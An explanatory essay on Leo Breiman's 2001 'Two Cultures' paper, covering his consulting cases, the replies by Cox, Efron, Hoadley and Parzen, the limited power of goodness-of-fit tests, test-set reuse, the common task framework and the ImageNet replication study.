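# The two cultures of statistics: Breiman's case for prediction over data models, the replies, and what they anticipated in deep learning

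## The 2001 dispute among statisticians and its vocabulary

In August 2001 the journal *Statistical Science* published a paper by Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, with comments by four other statisticians and Breiman's reply. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained that almost all statisticians assumed a probability mechanism for how the data arose, estimated its parameters, and treated the estimates as facts about the world. He called such a mechanism a *data model*. He wanted statisticians to also use *algorithmic models*, which are rules that turn inputs into predictions without describing how the data arose. He and Wang (2021), in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*, pointed out that others had raised the same concern earlier, including John Tukey of Princeton and Bell Labs. They attributed the unusual influence of Breiman's paper to its bluntness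 and timing.

### Breiman's career and two consulting projects

Breiman (1928–2005) began as a pure mathematician, earning his doctorate at Berkeley in 1954 and then tenure at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a probability theorist. He resigned (in 1967, according to Stone's 2010 *Selected recollections of my relationship with Leo Breiman*) and spent thirteen years as a consultant. Cutler, his student and later his collaborator, notes in *Remembering Leo Breiman* (2010) that he had no formal training in statistics when he made the move, and suspects that this was part of why he did so well. Most of his jobs involved prediction, such as identifying a ship's class from its radar echo, a submarine's class from sonar, or the cause of a freeway jam while it was still forming. In his 2001 paper, he used two of his consulting jobs to explain where his views came from.

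One was a failed attempt to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded in the mid-1970s. The city's ozone problem was serious enough that officials kept children off the playgrounds on the worst days, and they issued their alerts in the morning. Traffic and exhaust fumes hardly varied from one weekday to the next, which left the weather to explain changes in ozone. Breiman and his colleagues had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, some from stations as far away as Oregon and Arizona. Statisticians call the weather readings the *predictors*, written x, and the next day's ozone level the *response*, written y. The team built its formula from the first five years of data, the *training set*, and kept aside the last two years, the *test set*, to check the formula on days not used to build it.

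The formula was a *linear regression*, which treats the response as a weighted sum of the predictors plus random noise ε:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Mx_M + \varepsilon$$

The usual procedure picks the weights b that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. If x₁ is temperature and b₁ is 3, each extra degree adds three units to the ozone forecast if the other readings stay the same. The team ran large regressions, dropped the weaker variables, added squares and products of the remaining ones, and pruned again. The final model still gave too many false alarms. Breiman regretted that he could not return to the problem with the tools available in 2001.

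The other project, for the EPA, worked. The agency was sampling thousands of chemical compounds a year for possible toxicity. A machine could measure a compound's mass spectrum (a record of how heavy the compound's fragments are) quickly and cheaply, but working out the chemical structure from the spectrum took a trained chemist a long time, and there were not enough chemists. Since many toxic compounds contain halogens such as chlorine, the agency asked only for a reliable way to tell from the spectrum whether chlorine is present. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, which he split at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing.

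The standard methods were hard to apply because they require the same list of predictors for every case, and a heavy molecule has a much longer spectrum than a light one. So Breiman built a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes–no questions such as "Is there a peak at this weight?" and, if so, "Is there a smaller one two units above it?" Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, here "chlorine" or "no chlorine". He looked up how chlorine appears in mass spectra and wrote 1,500 candidate questions that made sense for a spectrum of any length. The resulting tree was right 95% of the time, both on compounds with chlorine and on compounds without.

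Breiman had first thought of using trees while working on the ships, where the number of peaks in a radar profile changed with the angle of the ship. According to Cutler, the idea came to him "out of the blue". He then developed it with Charles Stone, Jerome Friedman and Richard Olshen into a method and a 1984 book, *Classification and Regression Trees* (CART). Friedman (2010) recalls in *Remembering Leo* that they wrote a book because Breiman was sure no statistics journal would ever publish the work.

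By then he had returned to university work, having joined the Berkeley statistics department in 1980. Before he joined, he had described decision trees to a friend in the department, whose first question was what the model for the data was. It also seemed to him that every article in the *Annals of Statistics*, the leading theoretical journal, opened by assuming that some model had generated the data. He was skeptical of neural networks when he went to his first conference on them in 1992, but he left convinced. He retired the next year and did much of his best-known work after that.

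### More of the working vocabulary

*Logistic regression* is the close relative of linear regression for yes-or-no responses. Instead of an ozone level it gives the probability p of, say, an ozone alert, and it sets the weighted sum equal to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Mx_M$$

A sum of 0 means a 50% chance of an alert and a sum of 2 means about 88%. Doctors like the method because each weight seems to show how much one risk factor matters.

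A *random forest*, Breiman's favorite, is a large number of decision trees, perhaps a hundred, whose answers count as votes. If 63 trees out of 100 predict "chlorine", the forest's prediction is chlorine. Voting helps only if the trees differ, and Breiman made them differ in two ways. Each tree is trained on its own random redraw of the training cases, with repeats allowed, which leaves out roughly 37% of them. At each branching, the program may choose only among a few predictors picked at random.

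A *neural network* consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and passes the result to the next layer. A network for recognizing handwritten digits might take a 16-by-16-pixel image as 256 numbers and output ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the errors on the training cases are small. The use of networks with many layers is called deep learning.

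In Breiman's glossary, a model's *generalization error* is its expected error on new cases from the same source as the training data. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is the share of wrong answers over an endless supply of new cases, so analysts can only estimate it. The chlorine tree's error rate of about 5% on its 5,000 test compounds is one such estimate. With only 150 patients, a separate test set would use up too much of the data, so analysts usually turn to *cross-validation*. They divide the patients into ten groups of fifteen, fit the model on nine groups, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test set. The average of the ten results is the estimate.

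*Bias* and *variance* are two ways in which a prediction goes wrong. Suppose that on days with a certain kind of weather the ozone level averages 120, and that three teams, each with a different sample of past days, use the same method and predict 90, 100 and 110. Their average is 100, so the method runs 20 too low however one draws the sample, and that is its bias. The scatter of the three predictions around 100 is its variance. For squared errors the pieces add up exactly:

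$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is the part of the response that no formula based on these predictors could catch. A straight line through a curved relationship has high bias, because more data will not bend it. A big decision tree tends to have high variance.

Stone ran into the second problem in 1989, when he and a programmer used CART to generate trading signals for oil and currency futures. Small changes in the data, such as a slightly longer time series, gave very different signals. Stone reasoned that trees grown on slightly altered data would differ mainly by noise rather than bias, so averaging them should help. Averaging did make the signals steadier, but the client canceled the project. Breiman's forests also average many trees to reduce this noise.

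### Two boxes and two cultures

Breiman pictured the source of the data as a black box. Predictors go in one side, responses come out the other, and the analyst cannot see how nature connects them inside. An analyst may want the data for *prediction* of the responses to future inputs, or for *information* about how nature connects the inputs to the responses.

To get either, the analyst builds a second box, the model's box, to imitate nature's. In what Breiman called the data modeling culture, analysts fill this box with a specific random mechanism, such as a linear regression, a logistic regression, or the Cox model, which relates how long patients survive to their characteristics. They check the model by examining the gaps between observed and fitted values and by running goodness-of-fit tests, which give a yes-or-no answer on whether the data are compatible with it. In the algorithmic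 modeling culture, analysts treat the inside of nature's box as complex and unknown. They look for a function of x that predicts y, such as a tree, a forest or a neural network, and judge it by its accuracy on cases outside the training set. Breiman admitted that the model's box may then be nearly as hard to see into as nature's. He drew three lessons from this culture's successes and named them Rashomon (many different models are about equally accurate), Occam (the most accurate models are generally not simple) and Bellman (a great many variables can be a blessing).

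Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, "many in other fields". He gave no source for the figures, and they are probably best taken as rhetoric. Bickel, a friend and Berkeley colleague, wrote in *Leo Breiman* (2010) that he came to believe Breiman loved to take extreme positions in public, for the excitement and to provoke clear statements of the opposite view. Bickel found him much subtler in private.

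The second culture was also older than Breiman's paper might suggest. The historian Jones (2018) traces it in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* to the pattern recognition work of the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers with military funding tried to get machines to pick out features in photographs and cared little whether their methods explained anything. Much of this work happened in company laboratories and engineering departments, out of sight of academic statisticians.

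*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) gives a rough picture of how the balance has shifted since 2001 among people who use these methods. It covers 4.9 million papers from 1990 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts name at least one of 255 techniques. Logistic regression is the most common technique over the whole period, at 11%, but it and linear regression have been losing share since 2016, while deep learning has grown very fast. The papers come from every science, so they cannot confirm or refute a guess about statisticians in 2001.

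### The four replies

In his rejoinder to the discussants, Breiman wrote that Emanuel Parzen and Bruce Hoadley were "more or less in agreement", Brad Efron had serious reservations, and D. R. Cox was in "downright disagreement".

Cox, the Oxford statistician after whom the Cox survival model is named, called Breiman's portrait of mainstream statistics a thought-provoking caricature. He said he would start from a question or a scientific hypothesis, whereas Breiman started from data. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box is sometimes the better choice for short-term forecasts. But he held that much prediction concerns conditions quite unlike those in the data, and that it becomes unreliable without some understanding of the underlying process.

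Efron, of Stanford, welcomed the new algorithms and wanted much more theory to explain when they work. He thought Breiman overstated the role of prediction, since the ultimate goal of most statistical surveys is to identify causes. He also thought the point of science is to open black boxes.

Hoadley worked for Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company. He reported that its engineers had been doing algorithmic modeling since the 1960s without calling it that. He disagreed mildly with Breiman on two points, arguing that good results on a test set do not guarantee good results later, because things change, and that a model can be both accurate and readable by the client.

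Parzen, of Texas A&M University, agreed that conventional data modeling practice needed reform and that algorithmic methods belonged in every statistician's tool kit. He preferred to call Breiman's two goals "management", meaning practical answers for short-run decisions, and "science", meaning lasting knowledge of nature.

Parzen also objected to dividing statistics into only two cultures. He said it has many, and that people at any specialized workshop, whether on Bayesian methods, robust methods or maximum entropy, wonder why all statisticians don't think as they do. He promoted a culture of his own, based on quantiles, the values below which a given fraction of the data falls. Breiman barely contested the objection, but said he liked his division because it was clear cut: "are you modeling the inside of the box or not?" By that test, he classed Bayesians as data modelers.

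Breiman's distinction sorts the textbook cases. *Mere Renovation is Too Little Too Late* (2015), an essay on the teaching of statistics, gives the two-sample t-test as the standard example of the first culture and the classification tree as the standard example of the second. The t-test assumes that two sets of measurements come from bell-shaped distributions and checks whether their averages differ by more than chance would explain, so it models the inside of the box. Yet Parzen had cited the same t-test as an example of management, because its inventor devised it to improve Guinness beer. Parzen was dividing methods by what an answer is for, rather than by what goes into the box, so his split and Breiman's need not classify a method the same way.

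Others have found the boundary less clear than Breiman did. According to *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), even the statement that y equals some unknown function of x plus noise is a data model, and Breiman repeatedly conflated data models in general with *parametric* ones, whose form the analyst fixes in advance except for a few numbers. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, adds that "algorithmic modeling" combines two separate things, a way of building a predictor and a way of judging one. The second can be used without the first. The ozone forecast, for example, was a linear regression, but it was judged a failure because of its false alarms.

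## What an assumed model of the data can establish

Breiman's objection to data models starts from a point he considered a truism. Conclusions drawn from a fitted model's estimates are about the model's mechanism, and they hold for nature only if the model resembles nature closely enough. Hardly any statistician would deny this, but Breiman added the contentious claim that the checks statisticians usually run cannot show that a model is close enough. He wanted to replace those checks with a test of accuracy on unseen cases.

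### The salary regression

His main example was the linear regression formula from the ozone project, with an added assumption about the noise. He labeled it (R):

$$(R)\qquad y = b_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m x_m + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The last part means the noise follows a bell curve centered on zero, with the same spread σ for every case. (R) also treats the cases as independent draws. An analyst can make forecasts without these assumptions, but the textbook significance tests depend on them.

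Several decades before 2001, a well-known academic statistician used the regression model (R) to test whether a university's faculty salaries showed gender discrimination. The study covered all the personnel files. Salary was the response, and the predictors were a yes-or-no variable for gender and 25 variables describing academic performance, such as papers published, journal quality and teaching record. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and according to Breiman people accepted this "as gospel".

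Significance at 5% means only that if (R) produced the salaries and the true gender coefficient were zero, an estimate at least as far from zero as the study's would turn up less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that (R) is correct. David Freedman, a Berkeley colleague whom Breiman praised as one of the few published critics of such work, argued more generally in *From Association to Causation via Regression* (1997) that an analyst can test a hypothesis H if the background assumptions A, B and C hold, but that if they are in doubt, so is whatever the analyst infers about H.

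A made-up faculty shows how the verdict can go wrong. It has as many women as men, and every professor earns $50,000 plus $1,000 for each paper up to the tenth. Half the women have no papers and half have ten, while half the men have ten and half have thirty. Pay depends only on papers, so men and women with ten papers earn the same. Yet a linear regression of pay on papers and gender gives a coefficient of $200 per paper and −$2,000 for being a woman, as though women earned $2,000 less than men with the same number of papers. This happens because the model assumes every paper adds the same amount to pay, and part of the resulting error ends up in the gender coefficient. With some random noise in pay and enough professors, that coefficient will be significant at 5%.

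Breiman also asked whether anyone could answer the study's question from its files at all, and whether a significance test makes sense when the sample is the entire population. He complained that in such studies the only evidence given for the model was usually R², the share of the variation in the response that the formula accounts for, and that R² was often closer to zero than to one.

How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants from the regression. Freedman distinguished summarizing data, predicting the response, and predicting the result of an intervention. A summary or a prediction of the response depends only on the weighted sum as a whole, but a claim about an intervention, or about what would have happened if something had been different, depends on the individual weights. A charge of discrimination is a claim about what would have happened, because it concerns what a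 woman would have earned as a man.

One of Freedman's examples was an 1899 study in which Yule asked whether giving relief outside the poorhouse created more paupers. In metropolitan districts, Yule's coefficient for outside relief was 0.755 for 1871–81 and 0.324 for the next decade. If the coefficient had been a stable fact about English poverty, it should not have dropped by more than half. Yule seems to have had doubts too, because he wrote in a footnote that "due to" should strictly be read as "associated with".

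### What goodness-of-fit tests can detect

Breiman thought the available checks on a model like (R) were weak. He simulated a regression problem in seven dimensions and gradually made the true relationship less linear. The standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject linearity until the nonlinearity was extreme. He considered plots of the residuals (the gaps between observed and fitted values) no better, and recalled a 1993 seminar at which William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted that the method could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. The standard tests also no longer apply once the analyst has dropped or added variables to make the model fit.

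The reason for the weakness is easiest to see with a chi-square test. Suppose a model can be wrong in k separate ways, or *directions*. The salary model, for example, could be missing the square of a variable or the product of two. For each direction, the analyst computes a score that behaves like a standard normal variable if the model is right, then squares the scores and adds them up. The test has k *degrees of freedom*, and the total averages k if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the average rises by an amount called the *noncentrality*, which measures how much evidence of the misfit the data contain. The table shows how the test performs at the 5% level as the number of directions changes and the noncentrality stays at 10.

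| Degrees of freedom | Average total, model right | Average total, model wrong | Total needed to reject | Chance of detecting the misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 3.84 | 88.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 18.31 | 54.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 124.34 | 17.5% |

The evidence of misfit is the same in every row. But with 100 directions the total has a standard deviation of about 14 even when the model is right, so an extra 10 is hard to detect. To restore 88.5% power, the analyst would need a noncentrality of about 48, which takes nearly five times as many professors because noncentrality grows in proportion to the number of cases. A hundred directions is a realistic number, since the 25 performance variables in the salary study have 300 pairwise products.

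A cleverer test would not get around this. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit for every possible test of whether a sample comes from one given distribution, which is a simpler problem than checking a regression. If α is the false-alarm rate, λ the noncentrality and powerᵢ the chance of detecting a departure in direction i, then over any set of mutually perpendicular directions

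$$\sum_i (\text{power}_i - \alpha)^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{\lambda}-1\right)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of directions, so the same limit applies however many there are. With α = 5% and λ = 4, the limit is about 2.5. A two-sided test aimed at the correct direction would detect a departure of this size 52% of the time. A test with equal power in 100 directions would detect it at most 21% of the time, and one with equal power in 1,000 directions at most 10%. The limit is the same at every sample size, provided one scales the departures to what a sample of that size could reveal. Janssen did not find the result surprising, but he concluded that statisticians should find out which departures the tests in their software detect best.

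Breiman had cited an unpublished manuscript on the same problem, which came out five years later as *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses* (Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, 2006). It was "hopeless", Bickel and colleagues agreed, to expect reasonable power in more than a few perpendicular directions. Even well-known all-purpose tests detect some departures better than others. Kolmogorov's test, applied to numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, mainly detects a wrong share of numbers below one half. Bickel and colleagues proposed picking the few departures that matter for the scientific question, putting most of the power there, and keeping a little for gross errors elsewhere.

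In the invented faculty, a test of whether pay flattens out at high publication counts would need one degree of freedom and would probably expose the false gender gap, but an analyst would first have to suspect the flattening. Breiman was therefore right about all-purpose tests, but his conclusion does not extend to tests designed to check a particular worry. Even Cox, his sharpest critic, wrote in his comment that "unfocused tests of model adequacy are rarely helpful".

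Some assumptions still cannot be fully tested with the data. Freedman's *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) shows that no test can check whether observations are independent against every form of dependence. Nor can any test check for every violation of the Cox survival model's central assumption, that a risk factor multiplies the death rate by the same amount at all times. Support for assumptions like these has to come from outside the data.

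This is a problem for Breiman's side too. He wrote that the theory of algorithmic models makes only one assumption, that the cases are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. That is much less than (R) assumes, but it includes independence, which no general test can establish.

### Cox's defense and Breiman's concessions

Cox, who called Breiman's account a caricature, granted that it roughly fit many analyses by nonstatisticians or by statisticians in a hurry. He asked whether those analyses still capture the essence of the data, and he suspected that poor data and poor study design limit the conclusions more often than poor analysis does. He also thought journals were a bad guide to good practice, because they print analyses mostly to illustrate a technique. He pointed out that the paper introducing the Cox model had compared several alternatives, though he doubted that many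 who cited it had read it.

Breiman replied that he and Cox disagreed about the word "mainstream". If you count the people who do their statistics with packaged software, he said, his version outnumbers Cox's by at least 100 to 1. The ratio was a guess, but he had been one of those people himself, as a consultant with little more than a package's regression and discriminant programs. The two men seem to have been describing different populations, and both descriptions may well be accurate. But all-purpose tests are just as weak when a careful statistician uses them, so if careful work is more trustworthy, it must be for some other reason.

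Cox listed several requirements for a statistical model, taken from a 1996 book he wrote with Nanny Wermuth. The model should connect with background knowledge and earlier work, and give some indication of the process that generated the data. Its main parameters should each have a clear subject-matter meaning. It should describe the haphazard variation well enough to give a meaningful estimate of precision, and it should fit adequately. Cox listed fit last and said it was not the primary basis for choosing a model. By these standards, the salary regression has one merit, because its gender coefficient has a clear meaning as a pay gap in dollars. It does badly at representing the generating process, since a dean is unlikely to set salaries by adding up 25 weighted scores.

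Breiman went to the same book to see how the approach works in practice. Its first worked example has 68 diabetes patients and seven predictors. The book fits several linear regressions, checks residual plots and reports an R² of 0.34, which it considers reasonably large for the field. None of its four examples estimates predictive accuracy. Breiman admitted that it was unfair to judge Cox by a small illustration in a book. He had tried to get one of the data sets for a rival analysis, but could not get it before his reply was due.

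For records like the personnel files, Cox's strongest point was about defective data. Data can have measurement errors, gaps, and biases from how the cases got into the sample, and he found it hard to see how to deal with some of these without probability models. If badly paid women tend to leave the university, for example, they will be missing from the files, and the pay gap among those who stay will look too small. Holding out some of the files as a test set will not help, because these women are missing from the held-out files too, so the analyst has to assume something about who leaves.

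Breiman doubted that more modeling could make error-ridden data accurate. He had worked on the proposed adjustment of the 1990 US census, and he concluded from thousands of pages of evaluation documents that the adjustment estimates were largely the result of bad data. He said no amount of modeling could have settled that. He may have been right about the census, but there somebody could go back and inspect the sources of error. When nobody can find the professors who left, the analyst has to assume something about them, whether or not the assumption is written down.

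Breiman accepted data models in more cases than his reputation suggests. He wrote that a data model is appropriate when the science is known well enough to fix everything except the values of the parameters. In an example from Freedman's history of regression, Gauss used the method to fit orbits to astronomical observations, where its assumptions held to a very good approximation. Breiman also accepted simple models when a policy decision cannot wait for better data, or when there is too little data to resolve a complex problem. In the second case, a model may still give some qualitative understanding and suggest what to measure next.

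### Models that nobody takes to be true

Kass rejected Breiman's starting point, arguing that Breiman held models to an "unrealizable standard" by treating them as claims about the chance mechanism that produced the data. On that reading, models would apply only where there is real random sampling, or in statistical and quantum physics. Kass sees a model as a description of the regularity and variability in the data, made for a particular purpose. He tells students to find out what it takes to "break" a model.

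His example of good practice is a 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers by Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace. Historians agreed on who wrote 70 of the 85 papers, but 12 could have been by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. Mosteller and Wallace modeled how often each man used 165 selected words, treating the words as independent. They knew the model could not be exactly right, so they examined how much the correlations might matter, whether a few words had too much influence, and whether simpler methods without the same assumptions agreed. They also spent two pages on the possibility of fraud or gross error. The evidence favored Madison decisively for ten of the papers and strongly for the other two.

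This is a good answer to the claim that a false model is worthless, but the case was favorable because authorship has a right answer and 70 papers showed how the candidates wrote. The salary study had no group of professors for whom anyone knew the true amount of discrimination.

Analysts can also use a regression without believing that its model is true. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) treats the fitted line as an approximation to the true relationship, whatever its shape. A coefficient then describes the best straight-line approximation for that population, and analysts can estimate it with a margin of error without assuming (R). He and Wang similarly describe data models as working models, and point to robust variance formulas that keep the inference valid in large samples when parts of the model are wrong.

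On this reading, the −$2,000 coefficient in the invented faculty is correct. It is the gender gap in the best linear approximation, and more data would confirm it, but it still isn't discrimination. It also depends on who works there. If the men had the same publication counts as the women, the same pay rule would give a coefficient of zero. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) warns that such quantities need not be meaningful for every population. A claim of unfair treatment needs a separate argument.

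### Data models, parametric models and generative models

In *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, Mentch and Hooker complain that Breiman conflated data models with parametric models such as (R). Much of his criticism applies only to parametric models. If an analyst assumed that salary was some unknown smooth function of the predictors plus noise, that would still be a data model, but it could fit pay that flattens out after ten papers, and the false gender gap would mostly disappear. Missing variables and missing professors would cause as much trouble as before.

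The word *generative* is also confusing because it has three uses. *Data Science* (2025) restates Breiman's division as "generative versus predictive modeling", where "generative" means roughly what he meant by a data model. In AI, the word usually refers to a system that can produce new text or images. *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) defends a third use, in which researchers make up several artificial sources of data and study how a successful algorithm behaves on each, without believing that any of them produced the real data.

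A large language model is a hard case for these definitions. It takes a text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole text:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A language model can write new text by drawing one token after another. It is therefore generative in the AI sense, and *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) emphasizes that its output is random. It is also parametric in the trivial sense that its designers fix the number of weights before training.

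Although it assigns probabilities to texts, a language model belongs with the algorithmic models. Breiman's test for a data model was whether the analyst is modeling the inside of nature's box. The formula above is true of any probability distribution over texts, so it contains no hypothesis about how people write. Cox required parameters to be meaningful, but nobody interprets any one of a language model's billions of weights as a fact about English or its speakers.

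Like a language model, Mosteller and Wallace's model gave probabilities for words in a text. It was a data model because its parameters were the rates at which Hamilton and Madison used particular words, and the conclusion about the disputed papers rested on those rates. Whether something is a data model depends as much on how people use it as on its form. A linguist who took a language model's probabilities as estimates of how often English speakers finish a sentence in a given way would be making a claim about the speakers, and would need evidence from them.

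## Accuracy on unseen cases as the test of a model

Breiman proposed replacing goodness-of-fit tests with a direct comparison between nature's box and the model's. An analyst puts a case x into nature's box and gets an output y, then puts the same x into the model's box and gets an output y′. The closer y′ is to y over many cases, the better the model imitates nature. Breiman considered this the most obvious way to judge a model, and it can be used on a data model as easily as on a random forest.

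Goodness-of-fit tests can't rank two models that both pass, but predictive accuracy can. It also exposes models that predict barely better than a trivial guess. Breiman told Efron that if a medical model hardly beats the guess that every patient survives, nobody should put much faith in the causes it identifies.

A model has to be tested on new cases because a formula with enough parameters can match its training data, including the noise. Breiman complained that the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* rarely published estimates of accuracy on new cases, from either a test set or cross-validation.

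### What a test set estimates

Call the finished model f and the source of the cases D. The analyst wants to know the generalization error, L_D, but can observe only L_S, the share of errors on the n cases of the test set S:

$$L_D(f)=P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)\neq y\big), \qquad L_S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

Essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning uses the second quantity as a stand-in for the first, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out. This works if the test cases are independent draws from the same unchanged source as the future cases, and if nobody used them to build or choose the model. The test error is then right on average, and an observed accuracy a has a standard error of

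$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The chlorine tree was 95% accurate on 5,000 compounds, which gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Its true accuracy on compounds like those in the database was probably between 94.4% and 95.6%.

The formula does not include the number of predictors or the complexity of the model, which is probably the best argument for Breiman's criterion. An all-purpose goodness-of-fit test gets weaker as the number of possible faults grows, but 5,000 test cases measure the accuracy of a huge neural network as precisely as that of a one-variable regression.

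Dependence between cases can be easy to miss. A random split like the one for the chlorine compounds would have been a mistake for the ozone data, because consecutive days tend to have similar weather and ozone levels, so most test days would have had a near-copy in the training set. Holding out the last two years avoided this, but those 730 or so days still carried less information than 730 unrelated ones would have.

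### Peeking at the test set

Hoadley observed that every algorithmic method has settings to tune, and that analysts in industry and academia sometimes look at the test sample while tuning them. He called this the same kind of tinkering that spoils goodness-of-fit tests, a practice Breiman had criticized among data modelers. He asked how analysts could optimize their results and still get an unbiased estimate of the generalization error.

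Suppose a team tests 100 models, each truly 90% accurate, on the same 1,000 cases. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to be 92.4% accurate. On new cases it will be right 90% of the time. Testing 10,000 models instead of 100 would raise the best score by only a little over one more point. A bigger test set shrinks the overestimate, so on 10,000 cases the best of 100 models would appear to be about 90.8% accurate.

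Reusing a test set can do far more damage when the analyst builds new models from the scores of old ones. Suppose 100 models guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no test cases. By luck, some score a little above 50% and some a little below. The analyst reverses the answers of those below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100. The vote will be right on about 60% of the test cases but only about half of new ones. With 1,000 random models, it will be right on about 79% of the test cases. For yes-or-no problems, the worst-case overestimate of accuracy from k models on n cases grows like √(k/n), according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019).

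Cross-validation does not solve this problem. In a brief comment, Efron called it "an uncertain methodology" that deserved more scrutiny. One difficulty is that its margin of error is itself uncertain. For ten-fold cross-validation on 150 patients with an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be 3.3 percentage points if the results were independent. They are not quite independent, because any two of the ten training sets share 120 of their 135 patients.

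*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst uses the same held-out data twice, first to see which variables correlate with the answer and then to check a classifier built from those variables. The classifier looks more accurate than it is, and cross-validation would not have prevented this, because the same data would still have been used for both steps. The paper proposes putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If the training result and the held-out result roughly agree, the program reports only the training result. Otherwise it reports the held-out result with random noise added. This partly answers Hoadley's question, though most analysts keep a third set of cases for tuning and try not to touch the test set until the end.

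Ordinary tuning seems to do less harm than the worst case would suggest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined how often automated searches moved to settings that scored better on the tuning data but worse on new data. About 60% of the searches showed no such effect, and repeated cross-validation reduced it considerably compared with a single held-out set. A credit scorecard that Hoadley built is also reassuring. It used 27 characteristics, where about 15 was typical, and this "Fat Scorecard" beat a thinner one on the usual test sample and on samples from one, two and three years later.

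### The common task framework

Breiman described the prediction culture's methods and its standard of success, but the statistician David Donoho argues that Breiman missed its "secret sauce", which the linguist Mark Liberman calls the *common task framework*. In this framework, everyone gets the same public training data and competes at the same prediction task. A referee runs each entry on a hidden test set, scores it by a fixed rule, and reports the score.

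The framework grew out of a collapse in funding. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation, judged it prone to "glamor and deceit", and all but ended its government support for decades. When the Pentagon's research agency DARPA resumed funding in the late 1980s, it had the government's standards institute, now called NIST, hold the test data and do the scoring, so researchers could no longer win money with an elegant theory of language. Liberman found that in fields run this way, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off at a rate that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the decline comes from many small improvements.

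Donoho claims that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. This is some evidence that the framework helps, but a field can hold such contests only if it has clear right answers and data that are easy to collect, and both would help machine learning succeed even without contests. Breiman's paper mentions an early example, a 1992 NIST contest for programs that read handwritten digits. MNIST, a later benchmark made from NIST's digits, now leaves little room for improvement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes in 10,000 test images.

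The fixed score can also be the wrong one. Hoadley gave the example of a fraud department with enough staff to check only 0.5% of transactions. The department wants those checks to save as many dollars as possible, and the model with the fewest misclassifications may not save the most. Netflix paid a million dollars for the winning entry in its contest to predict what customers would like, but never used the winning algorithm.

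### Rebuilding ImageNet

The framework encourages the reuse of test data that Hoadley worried about, and deep learning researchers have reused it on a much larger scale than he probably expected. Much of the progress in deep learning relied on ImageNet, a photo collection used to test how well programs sort pictures into 1,000 categories. By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same labeled test images for almost a decade, and had often tuned their models on them directly.

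Recht and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to pick out those that fit each category. Then they chose ten images per category, 10,000 in all, matching the originals by the share of workers who had selected each image. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. Their ImageNet results for a few of the models were:

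| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' rankings hardly changed. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain it, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point.

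Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If reuse had inflated the old scores, the newest models should instead have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them on the old images for longest. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They acknowledged that reuse might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not have changed the rankings or the relationship between old and new scores.

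They also showed how much the choice of images affects scores. They made another test set from the same pool of photos, using the ten images per category that workers had selected most often. All the labels were still correct, but the average score was 2.1 points above the original instead of 11.8 below. The difference in average score between these two test sets was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks in the study.

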